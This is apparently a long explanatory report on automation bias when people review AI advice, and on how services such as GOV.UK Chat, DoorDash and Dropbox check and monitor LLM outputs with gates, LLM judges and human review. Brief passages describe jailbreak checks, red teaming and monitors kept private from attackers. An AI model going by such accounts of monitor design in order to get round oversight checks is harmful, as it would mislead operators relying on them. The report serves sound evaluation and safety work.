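### Deliberately wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan asked 44 physicians to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations for each case, but the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations given to half of them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an average reasoning score of 73.3% for the physicians given the errors and 84.9% for the others. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the second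 group.

These figures average over all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, first-choice accuracy on the flawed ones was only about 62%. Reading wrong advice probably had a larger effect than this suggests, because consulting ChatGPT was optional and only about 70% of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The comparison group had correct advice, so the trial can't show whether the physicians would have done better without advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) measured this by asking 259 clinicians in nine US states to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of the three. Each clinician handled three cases alone and then six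 with AI predictions. Three of those six cases contained predictions that the researchers had marked as harmful, and about 89% of the predictions marked this way were wrong.

On those predictions, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time alone and 50% of the time when they saw the AI's answer. With the AI's answer, they missed more necessary treatments (41%, up from 31%) and gave more unnecessary ones (55%, up from 40%). The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain some of the drop.

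Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

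### Why some studies find almost no automation bias

Other studies report much lower figures. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which introduces the tool it tests, eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI. They adopted a harmful AI error in 12 observations, or 0.2% of the total. In another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), the figure was about 7%.

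The 0.2% is a share of all observations, including those where the AI was right. If a tool is wrong in 2% of cases and its reviewers approve every error, the rate of automation bias measured this way would be only 2%, even though the reviewers caught nothing. An operator needs to know m, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers approve.

The share of wrong advice in a test can also affect the result. In the Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations in one group were wrong, whereas a live service may get 2% wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Dell'Acqua's explanation, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, is that people have less reason to make an effort when the AI is better. A test with many errors may therefore give a value of m that is too low for a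 system that is nearly always right.

Low stakes could distort the results in the other direction. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. In all four studies without the bias, experts did tasks that fitted their work. But the mammogram and respiratory-failure experiments found large effects among experts doing familiar kinds of task, so low motivation can't be the whole explanation.

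### Cadets, judges and admissions officers

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. On the easier aircraft, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for 702 young people with a university education. In a statistical model restricted to trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the other group.

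Military training may explain the difference, as the paper suggests, but cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the public took the test three years earlier. The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates algorithm aversion, because the trials seem to include cadets who already agreed with the advice and had no reason to switch. The paper counts 516 cadet trials, close to the roughly 519 expected if every easier round with AI advice were included (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, advice in 44% of rounds).

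Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that the source of the advice had "undergone extensive testing and training", compared with 4.6% when told it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust, but the experiment randomised whether the advice was correct, so the label was no guide to its accuracy. An operator who tells reviewers that a system is thoroughly tested may make them more likely to approve its errors as well as its correct outputs.

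Professionals who override an AI's advice don't always improve on it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes one experiment in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. In a study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they noticed relevant facts it lacked. Those who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, a weak predictor of whether a defendant will break the terms of release.

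Some experts barely respond to an algorithm's advice. In a field experiment in college admissions, arbitrary differences in an algorithm's predictions hardly changed decisions (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*). That protects applicants from arbitrary predictions, but if reviewers pay so little attention to the algorithm, correct predictions won't help much either.

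### Evidence that a reviewer can check

The most encouraging result from outside medicine comes from law, in a study of default judgments, where a court rules for the person who sued because the other side didn't respond. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that checks debt cases against seven legal requirements. For each requirement, it gives a verdict and quotes the supporting passages from the case file. The software keeps only quotes it can find in the original.

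The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave them 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The assistant's errors were real rather than planted. The students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 26% faster when they used the assistant. It made them much better at requirements that involve searching many pages for a fact, such as the date of the last payment.

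Average accuracy over the seven requirements was 88% for students alone, 93% for the assistant alone and 94% for the two together. Worledge and colleagues say the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. If so, the students must also have overruled at least 3% of its correct verdicts, because the combined accuracy would otherwise have been higher.

Suppose the support service's reviewers miss 50% of the wrong drafts they see (m) and spoil 3% of the good ones (f). The threshold for escalating a draft rises from 4% to about 13%. Of the 1,800 wrong answers that the gate blocks each day, 900 would still reach customers, and the reviewers would spoil 147 good ones. With the 200 that the gate missed, customers would get about 1,250 wrong answers a day. The gate is still worth having, because 27% of the drafts it blocks are wrong, which is above the 13% threshold. But it prevents far less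 harm than one would expect from its 90% catch rate.

### Explanations, warnings and deciding first

Quotations let a reviewer check a claim, but a fluent justification may persuade them without giving them anything to verify. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explaining an AI's decision doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

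Explanations can still help when they expose a contradiction. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the researcher Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which some loan officers could see which factors had driven an algorithm's recommendation. These officers didn't override the algorithm much more often, but they chose better cases to override, mainly those where the factors seemed inconsistent. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving many more bad ones, though frequent disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse.

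Warnings about particular recommendations also look promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average verdict of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

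The traffic light is an automatic checker that shows its result to a person. It may work less well in live use than in this trial, because other models can probably spot an error a researcher planted more easily than one they would make themselves. The trial tested the two cues together, so it doesn't show which one helped.

There is little evidence that it helps to have reviewers decide before they see the advice. Kahn and colleagues had everyone decide first, so they had no comparison group. The method also saves little time, because the reviewer still does the whole task.

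### Withholding the doubtful advice

If wrong advice does harm, the system could withhold it and leave the decision to the person. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by hiding predictions they had marked as harmful from about half of their clinicians, who saw the message "the model defers to you" instead. These clinicians were accurate 55% of the time when they saw the message, compared with 50% with wrong advice and 62% without AI.

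Unnecessary treatments fell back to 41%, about the same as without AI, but clinicians missed 42% of necessary treatments, as many as when they saw the wrong advice. They may have read the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though each had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. The effect appeared mainly among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool, though the study was too small to test that difference properly.

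This experiment suggests that a reviewer's error rates depend on how the case arrives, contrary to what the earlier calculations assumed. A support agent who sees "the assistant could not confirm this refund" may refuse a refund they would have granted if the customer had come to them directly. An operator should test the wording of escalation messages and count wrongful refusals separately from wrongful approvals.

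### Giving risky cases more attention

An AI score can also determine how much human review a case gets. A Swedish breast-screening trial tested this with about 106,000 women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk, and one radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms while two read the highest-risk ones.

Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026 that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. The extra detections might only be of harmless tumours, so an important check on this result is the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings. These cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

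Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, ecancer reported that month. When two radiologists read every scan, 100 scans need 200 readings. A 44% cut leaves 112, so only about 12 scans in 100 got a second reader.

At least one radiologist still read every scan, which makes this approach safer than a gate that releases low-risk cases without human review. The radiologists also had the software's support while reading, so the trial can't separate the benefit of better-directed attention from the benefit of the AI's help with individual scans.

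### When the AI checks the clinician

With AI Consult, a clinician decides and a language model looks for mistakes, which reverses the usual roles. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built it into its patient records. As the clinician documents a visit, GPT-4o reviews each stage and returns green for no concern, yellow for advice that the clinician may open, or red for a serious problem. A red alert opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, but they can still leave their decision unchanged.

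Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half of the clinicians in each clinic. Independent physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The paper's other figures imply that treatment errors occurred in roughly 48% of visits in the AI group and 55% in the other group. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

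OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees were authors. GPT-4.1 also rated the visits, and its ratings showed 22% fewer treatment errors. That was a much larger reduction than the physicians' ratings showed, so a company that relied on GPT-4.1's ratings would have exaggerated the benefit.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at 16 Penda clinics that tested whether AI Consult improves patients' outcomes. The trial randomised 103 clinicians and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%).

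The AI group did slightly worse on these raw figures. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the trial found no significant difference.

### How raw and adjusted figures can disagree

The two figures can point in opposite directions if the groups saw different patients. In this invented example, AI lowers the failure rate at both clinics, but more of its patients come from the clinic where treatment fails more often:

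| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1%) |
| Both | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

Something similar probably happened in Kenya. The researchers randomised clinicians, some of whom saw many more patients than others. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another supplied 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the clinics with many AI patients, the raw comparison would make AI look worse than it was. The estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, though each was very imprecise. The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it's still compatible with no benefit.

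### Why fewer errors need not mean healthier patients

The physicians in the first study rated notes, which improve when a tool prompts clinicians to write down a missing detail, even if the patient gets the same care. In the 2026 trial, the notes again improved on every measure, but prescribing of antibiotics and malaria drugs did not clearly change.

Most patients in primary care also recover regardless of what the clinician does. Suppose treatment fails in 2.5% of visits where raters found a treatment error and 1.5% of visits where they didn't. Cutting such errors from 55% of visits to 48% would prevent 0.7 failures per 1,000 patients. Detecting a difference that small would take more than 600,000 patients in each group.

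The two studies are compatible because AI Consult can reduce the mistakes that reviewers find without measurably affecting patients within two weeks. The trial's estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a modest benefit is possible. The tool costs about four US cents per patient. Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that it caused serious harm, though they could have missed rare harms.

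### Alert fatigue

People who get too many warnings start to ignore them, including the important ones. Penda had this problem, called alert fatigue, during development. Early versions raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that were real but too common for clinicians to fix every time, so the team relaxed the standard. In one faulty version, acknowledging a red alert triggered another check of the half-written note, which produced another red alert.

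Even after these repairs, clinicians often left the problem unresolved. Penda ran AI Consult silently for the clinicians who didn't have it, to count how many of their visits would have ended with a red alert. In the first month, only slightly fewer visits ended that way among clinicians who saw the alerts. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against colleagues, and unresolved alerts became much rarer. The share of visits that triggered a red alert in the first place fell from 45% to 35% over the study.

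Ranking people by how often they satisfy the alerts is risky because it also rewards them for following bad ones. That risk looks small at Penda, where the greater problem was that clinicians ignored good advice. In the 2026 trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28% of cases.

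### Time to review

Reviewers also need enough time. At the Los Angeles court that Worledge and colleagues studied, staff spend an average of four minutes on a debt case with about 55 pages of documents. Trained research assistants needed 14 minutes to apply the same requirements. The court granted all 92 requests for a default judgment, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

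The support service could easily end up in the same position. Its gate blocks 6,700 drafts a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes 558 hours, or 70 people working eight-hour shifts. With 28 people, each draft gets two minutes. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that time pressure made automation bias more severe. It didn't find that the bias became more frequent, though the sample may have been too small to tell.

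An operator who can't hire more reviewers should send fewer drafts to the ones it has. With the better checker from the earlier example, the queue would be 2,780 drafts, and the same 28 people would have almost five minutes for each. Reviewers should also see the supporting passage for each claim beside the draft, so they spend the time checking claims instead of searching for sources.

The operator can measure m by adding known errors to the queue, provided the software stops any that reviewers approve from reaching customers. If reviewers miss 20 out of 100, the estimate is 20%, give or take 8 points. The planted errors should be about as rare and as hard to spot as real ones, because reviewers who expect one in every second draft will read more carefully than usual. The operator also needs drafts known to be correct, to measure f.

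Until it has those figures, a company should be careful about telling customers that a person has checked the advice. In a field experiment at a bank, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) found that customers relied more on AI advice when a human was involved. The customers found the advice more appealing, though they didn't believe the human had made it better. They were better off in the experiment, but if a hurried reviewer approves everything, customers will rely more on advice that is no more accurate than before.

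## What running services and their builders report

Trials like Penda's are rare. Most of what outsiders know about checks in daily use comes from the blog posts, design records and survey answers of the teams that run them. These accounts explain why a team chose one design over another and what went wrong, but they are much weaker evidence that the checks work. They usually lack a comparable group of users who went without the check, the team decides what counts as an error, and a company has more reason to publish a large improvement than a poor result.

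### One checking call instead of several

GOV.UK Chat has an unusually full public record. GDS built the first prototype in July 2023. A year later, red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, exposed problems that the developers didn't think they could solve by rewording the assistant's instructions. They decided to check each answer after the model had written it. *Output guardrails* (2024), their record of that decision, compares three designs:

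- A separate model call for each rule. This shows clearly which rule an answer broke, and each rule can have its own model, but it costs more, takes longer and uses up more of the supplier's limit on calls.
- One call, with all the rules in a single prompt. This is cheaper and faster, but the verdict is harder to interpret and a complex prompt is more likely to fail.
- A model trained for the job on artificial examples. The developers expected this to be accurate, but it would need a large training set and later retraining.

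The team chose the single call, with GPT-4o as the checker. This setup had been accurate in their tests and had used fewer resources than separate calls, though the record contains no figures. They also chose it partly because they wanted enough time to test the whole system before the live pilot. The team had done only preliminary work on a trained model, and according to the record, dropping that option left no evidence for a comparison.

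Running the separate calls in parallel would have avoided most of the extra delay, but not the extra cost. With seven rules, checking 10,000 answers a day would take 70,000 calls. The single call was also less opaque than the developers had feared, because it returns the number of each rule an answer broke.

The developers worried more about false blocks than about missed errors, because false blocks would make the assistant less useful and they considered some inappropriate answers acceptable in a closed pilot. This fits the earlier rule that a gate should withhold an answer when its chance of being wrong exceeds V/(V + L). The loss L from a bad answer is small with a few invited users but grows when the assistant opens to the public, so the gate should then become stricter.

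### Checks before and after the answer

The current assistant does much of its filtering before it writes anything. After the pattern check for personal data, one model call tests whether the question is a jailbreak, an attempt to trick the assistant into breaking its rules. According to *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, another call, the router, sorts questions by what the user wants, separating greetings and requests for advice from questions that GOV.UK content can answer, and chooses how to respond. If the published guidance covers only part of a question, the assistant gives a partial answer.

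The check on the finished answer comes last. The examples of its rules in *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* concern content that an answer must not contain, such as personal data, political rhetoric or advice on anything illegal. None of them concerns whether a tax threshold is right. GDS covers that mainly through evaluation outside the gate, using six criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
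| Groundedness | Answers keep strictly to the GOV.UK content that the software retrieved |
| Relevance and answer rate | Answers address the question, and the assistant handles out-of-scope questions correctly |
| Factual accuracy | Every fact agrees with GOV.UK |
| Factual completeness | Answers include all the necessary details |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent |
| Reputational safety | The service limits the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content |

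The team wanted each change to improve at least one criterion without making another worse. This rule is sensible but hard to apply with small tests. If a harmless change has a 5% chance of looking worse on each criterion, and results on the six criteria are independent, it has a 26% chance of looking worse on at least one.

GDS also tests parts of the assistant separately. Its public tool *govuk-chat-evaluation* typically gives one component a set of inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones, so GDS can trace a failure to a component such as the router or the retrieval step. The tool can use Amazon's Nova models as judges, which reduces the risk of a model favouring its own text, since Anthropic's Claude writes the answers. In October 2025, GDS listed a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, for routing questions, writing answers and checking them, so the gate lacks this protection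 and may miss some of the same problems the model missed when writing the answer.

Automatic monitoring of GOV.UK Chat flags possible safety and quality problems for people to review. The code that looks for unintended responses, *govuk-chat-monitoring*, is private, and so are the prompts, because the team found in testing that they would help attackers. Outsiders therefore can't tell what share of answers the monitor scores or how many problems it misses. Staff don't approve answers before users see them. Under "human review", the government's transparency record mentions only the user, who can check an answer by following its links.

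### What the pilots measured

GDS ran two public pilots, one on the web and one in the GOV.UK app. The figures come from the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026):

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed for quality | 1,084 | 1,338 |

Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90% in the latest, as judged by subject experts and automatic tools. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published government content, and many of the inaccurate answers dealt with only part of the question. The 10% error rate is therefore not directly comparable with the 2% in the running example, where every error is a wrong answer.

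The team changed its model supplier, retrieval, prompts and handling of unclear questions between the first test and the last, so it's impossible to say how much any one change contributed to the improvement. Judging by its published rules, the gate probably had little effect on accuracy.

The assistant answered 88% of in-scope questions. In the web pilot, it had sometimes given no answer because it couldn't interpret the wording, so the team made it ask users to clarify. If the 90% accuracy figure applies only to the questions it answered, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions got an accurate answer, 9 got an inaccurate one and 12 got none. The pilot results don't show how many of those 12 had a good draft that the gate blocked, although the 2024 record specifically listed false blocks as something to assess.

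GDS also counted 508 jailbreak attempts and reports that its safeguards stopped them all. With a sample of that size, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.6%. The count also includes only recognised attempts. If it came from the jailbreak check itself, any attempt that got past the check would be logged as an ordinary question.

The satisfaction figures are less certain. In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied. The app study analysed only 45 survey responses, and the percentages match 33 and 29 of those 45. If they are based on those responses, the margin of error is 13 or 14 points either way, even if the people who replied were typical of the 641 users.

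A minister said in reply to a parliamentary question in March 2026 that the government's assessment also includes independent evaluation, but gave no results from it (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### Why the gate prevents streaming

An answer takes 10.7 seconds on average, which the Government Digital Service considers acceptable and says still saves users time. But it also tested four answer speeds and three ways of displaying a response on 144 people, and they were more satisfied when answers came faster. The latest models have been more capable but slower.

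Streaming tested well with users, but it conflicts with the check on the finished answer, which needs the whole text. GDS says that streaming would require a substantial redesign of some of its guardrails.

The team could instead check each segment while the model writes the next, as in the SentGuard simulation described earlier. But a segment can be misclassified without the text that follows it. For example, "You don't have to pay tax on this" may look like personal advice until the next sentence lists the conditions. The team would have to measure again how often the check wrongly blocks text, this time on segments, and some users would see answers stop partway through.

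### Results since the launch

GDS made the assistant available to app users on 26 March 2026 without announcing it, and launched it officially on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports "the same level of performance" as in the pilot but gives no new figures for accuracy, answer rate or speed. The app had 563,000 registered users that month (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*), so about 1.4% of them had tried the assistant. Early users may ask different questions from those who come later.

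An outside test was less favourable. In May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for the public, asked the assistant a series of common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the assistant handled some of them well. Asked whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return, it gave the correct £10,000 threshold and added that other factors could still make a return necessary.

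It also made a serious mistake in answering a question about giving a house to a sister. Its answer was that no capital gains tax would arise, but the tax rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due.

A third answer was misleading. A user with a pension of £33,000 asked whether they had to give back their winter heating payment, and the assistant said no. The charge applies when total income exceeds £35,000, so the answer is right only if the person's other income is £2,000 or less. The reply then suggested checking total income, but a reader might stop at "No". This looks like a case for the clarifying questions GDS had introduced after the web pilot, since asking about other income would have settled it.

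LITRG concludes that accuracy on tax was lower than 90%, but gives no percentage and acknowledges that its sample was much smaller than GDS's. LITRG's questions may also have been harder than typical ones. The two results can both be true. If a fifth of all questions are about tax, and the assistant accurately answers 70% of those and 95% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 90%. Tax was among the topics users asked about most after the soft launch, so a separate accuracy figure for tax would be worth publishing.

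### DoorDash's first support assistant

*Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant for DoorDash couriers who contact support when something goes wrong during a delivery. The assistant summarizes the problem from the conversation and searches for similar past cases. It then gives a language model the help articles that resolved those cases, and the model writes a reply.

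DoorDash first tried a more sophisticated checking model, but it was slow and used so many tokens that it became too expensive. The company replaced it with a cascade:

1. Code compares the reply with short passages from the articles. If the reply closely matches one, the courier receives it.
2. If not, an LLM judge gets the reply, the articles and the conversation. It checks whether the articles support the reply, whether the reply fits the conversation and whether it complies with company policy.
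3. If the judge rejects the reply, the software can generate another and check that, or pass the courier to a human agent. Jia and colleagues favour human agents, because retries take time and relatively few replies fail.

The judge runs on fewer replies because it only checks those that fail the first check. But a reply that copies an article and changes one number will probably pass the first check, and replies that pass also skip the judge's policy check.

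Jia and colleagues report that the gate cut hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance issues by 99%. They don't give the number of errors before or after, or the share of replies that went to human agents. Without that share, the reductions are weak evidence of how well the checker works, because a gate that sent nine out of ten replies to staff at random would also cut the hallucinations that reach couriers by 90%. According to the post, DoorDash kept a high level of automation and the assistant helps thousands of couriers a day, so the gate was surely better than random, but we can't tell how much better.

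The account gives more detail on how the team chose what to monitor. Staff read thousands of transcripts and sorted quality into five aspects: retrieval, accuracy, language, coherence with the conversation and relevance. A stronger language model then answered open-ended questions about the transcripts. The team turned the most common problems into fixed questions or simple text rules, whose results are easier to count. People also read a random sample of transcripts, and the team uses their findings to calibrate the automatic scores. These readers can also find problems that nobody has written a question for.

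### Testing with simulated customers

By 2026, DoorDash had a different way of improving its support chatbot. *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator in which a language model plays the customer. Another model first extracts the customer's manner, story and goal from a real transcript. The simulated customer reacts to what the chatbot says, asks follow-up questions, and demands a human agent after repeated unhelpful replies. The simulator also supplies invented order details and refund decisions.

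Simulated customers make it possible to test whole conversations, while silent runs can evaluate only one reply at a time. More than 200 conversations can be simulated in under five minutes. But the simulated customer is also a model, and the tests will be too easy if real customers leave out an important detail that simulated ones always mention.

The team made one of its largest changes because reviewers noticed the chatbot misreading data and suggesting policies that didn't exist. Warne and colleagues suspected it was getting too many raw records, so they added a step that turns those records into a short structured summary. They tried dozens of versions. Some left out details the chatbot needed, and others were still cluttered. The final version cut hallucinations in the simulations by 90%.

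This result is separate from the 90% reduction in 2024, which came from a gate that stopped bad replies from reaching couriers. Here, the chatbot itself produced fewer bad replies, in test conversations the team had built from known failures. It would be wrong to combine the two into a 99% reduction.

Warne and colleagues say that the improvement carried over to live use, but they give no figure for it. The live improvement was probably smaller than 90%, because the team chose the final version after running many on its test cases, and a version chosen this way usually does somewhat worse on new cases. The test cases also came from conversations where too much data had caused trouble, so hallucinations with other causes may not have become rarer.

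To make the judge reliable, DoorDash asks it narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether the chatbot followed a given policy. Staff label a sample of conversations and compare the judge's verdicts with their own. Where the verdicts differ, they read the judge's reasons and revise the prompt, repeating the process until the judge is accurate enough. The final accuracy figure will be too high if the team measures it on the same conversations it used to revise the prompt. A second labelled sample, which nobody looks at until the prompt is final, would give a fairer figure.

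The same evaluations then apply at every stage of a change. The change must first pass a full simulation, which covers the chatbot's tone and its classification of problems as well as hallucinations. It then goes through an A/B test, and after release the judge scores live conversations with the same questions. This makes results easy to compare, but an error the judge can't recognise will get through every time. The main protection against that is the manual reviews at the start of each project.

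### Recalibrating a judge at Dropbox

*A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes how Dropbox tests Dash, an assistant that answers questions using a company's own files. Every proposed change to the software triggers a run of about 150 test questions, and judges score the answers within ten minutes. The tests include questions that the files can't answer and questions in languages other than English. Some requirements are absolute, such as including citations, and others are numerical limits, such as answering 95% of questions within five seconds. Tone and writing quality are only tracked on a dashboard.

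The team treats the judge as software that can break. Every few weeks, people label a sample of outputs, and the team compares their labels with the judge's verdicts. When they differ, the team changes the judge's prompt or switches to another model. Engineers also review 5% to 10% of the test suite by hand before each release, and trace each disagreement to a faulty prompt or a hallucination. For some languages and technical subjects, only a specialised judge gave fair scores.

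The review before each release can catch large faults in the judge but not small ones. If the suite had 150 questions, engineers would read 8 to 15 answers. Even if they agreed with the judge on all 15, the judge could still be wrong on up to 18% of the suite. The labels from the regular checks matter more, especially if the team keeps them and adds to them.

After a recalibration, the judge's new scores aren't comparable with the old ones, so the team should have both versions score the same stored answers and record the difference.

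Dropbox also samples live traffic and scores it in the background, so users don't wait. Kulkarni and colleagues track median scores over the past hour, six hours and day, and a sudden drop raises an alert or can trigger a rollback. Medians are good for detecting faults that affect most answers, such as a broken search index, but poor for detecting rare errors. If the share of bad answers rises from 2% to 10%, the median stays about the same. Plotting the share of low scores as well would help operators notice such errors.

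Many of the regressions that surprised the team came from prompt edits, not new models. Changing one word in an instruction could sharply reduce citation accuracy. This fits Commey's experiment with general-purpose prompt rules, and it's a good reason to run the tests on every edit, however small. The post doesn't report how often the judges agreed with people or how many faults still reached users, so readers can't tell from it how well the process works.

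### What teams with agents in service do

Blog posts from a few large companies can't show how common their practices are. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They concentrated on the 86 survey responses about agents that were in production or a pilot. All the questions were optional, so the numbers of answers are much smaller than 86 for some of the most interesting ones. The last column shows the uncertainty that follows from those numbers:

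| Practice | Answers | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check outputs | 31 | 74% | 57–86% |
| LLM judges check outputs | 31 | 52% | 35–68% |
| Rules check outputs | 31 | 42% | 26–59% |
| A response may take minutes or longer | 53 | 66% | 53–77% |
| The agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 60 | 68% | 56–79% |

The intervals assume a random sample, but this sample wasn't random. Many respondents came from the researchers' own networks and events, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The data are also a year old, and models and practice may have changed since.

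The 74% includes experts who help to build tests during development and users who judge the answers they receive, so it doesn't mean that a person approves every output in three-quarters of services. Teams could choose several methods, and of the 16 or so that used LLM judges, about 12 also used people. All the interviewed teams that used LLM judges combined them with human review.

Two of the interviewed teams use the judge to decide which outputs people review. One team's agent prepares insurance approval requests for clinicians. The judge gives every output a confidence score, and experts review the outputs with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores. Most of the sampled outputs are fine, but the team needs the sample to find errors that the judge misses.

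The paper doesn't report what share of confident outputs these teams sample. In the running example, staff checking a 1% sample of the 93,300 passed answers would read 933 each day, about two of them wrong. From one day's sample, the operator could estimate only that between 0.03% and 0.8% of passed answers are wrong. After a month, the sample would contain about 60 errors, enough for a fairly precise estimate and for staff to see what the errors have in common.

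Most of these agents have plenty of time for checks. Of the 20 interviewed teams, 15 had agents that could work in the background, and some of these processed requests hourly or overnight. An agent that needs five minutes is more than ten times as fast as the person who would otherwise do the job. Only five teams had agents that needed to respond in real time, including voice agents, for which delay was the main difficulty. The 66% is not evidence that customers in a support chat will wait for minutes.

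Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test cases with expected outputs and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring instead. Some worked in regulated fields without public data, where building a test set took months of expert work. Others served clients whose set-ups differed too much for a common test. The insurance team also gets its feedback late, because a mistake may only show up when a claim loses money or a patient's approval is delayed.

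Many teams limit the damage errors can do instead of trying to detect every one. One agent investigates software incidents but can only read data and write reports for engineers. Others can make changes only in an isolated copy of the system, and the result must pass rule-based tests before it goes live. Some teams keep old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade broke a working agent.

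The study can't show that human checking makes agents succeed, because the researchers looked for agents that had reached users. They would have missed any team that used the same checks but gave up before release.

### What operators don't publish

GDS published its accuracy figure voluntarily. Britain's Home Office has been less open about two tools for asylum cases, both built on GPT-4o. One summarises interviews with asylum seekers, and the other answers officials' questions about conditions and policy in the asylum seekers' home countries. In the Home Office's pilot, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete, and staff removed them. The summary tool went to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026.

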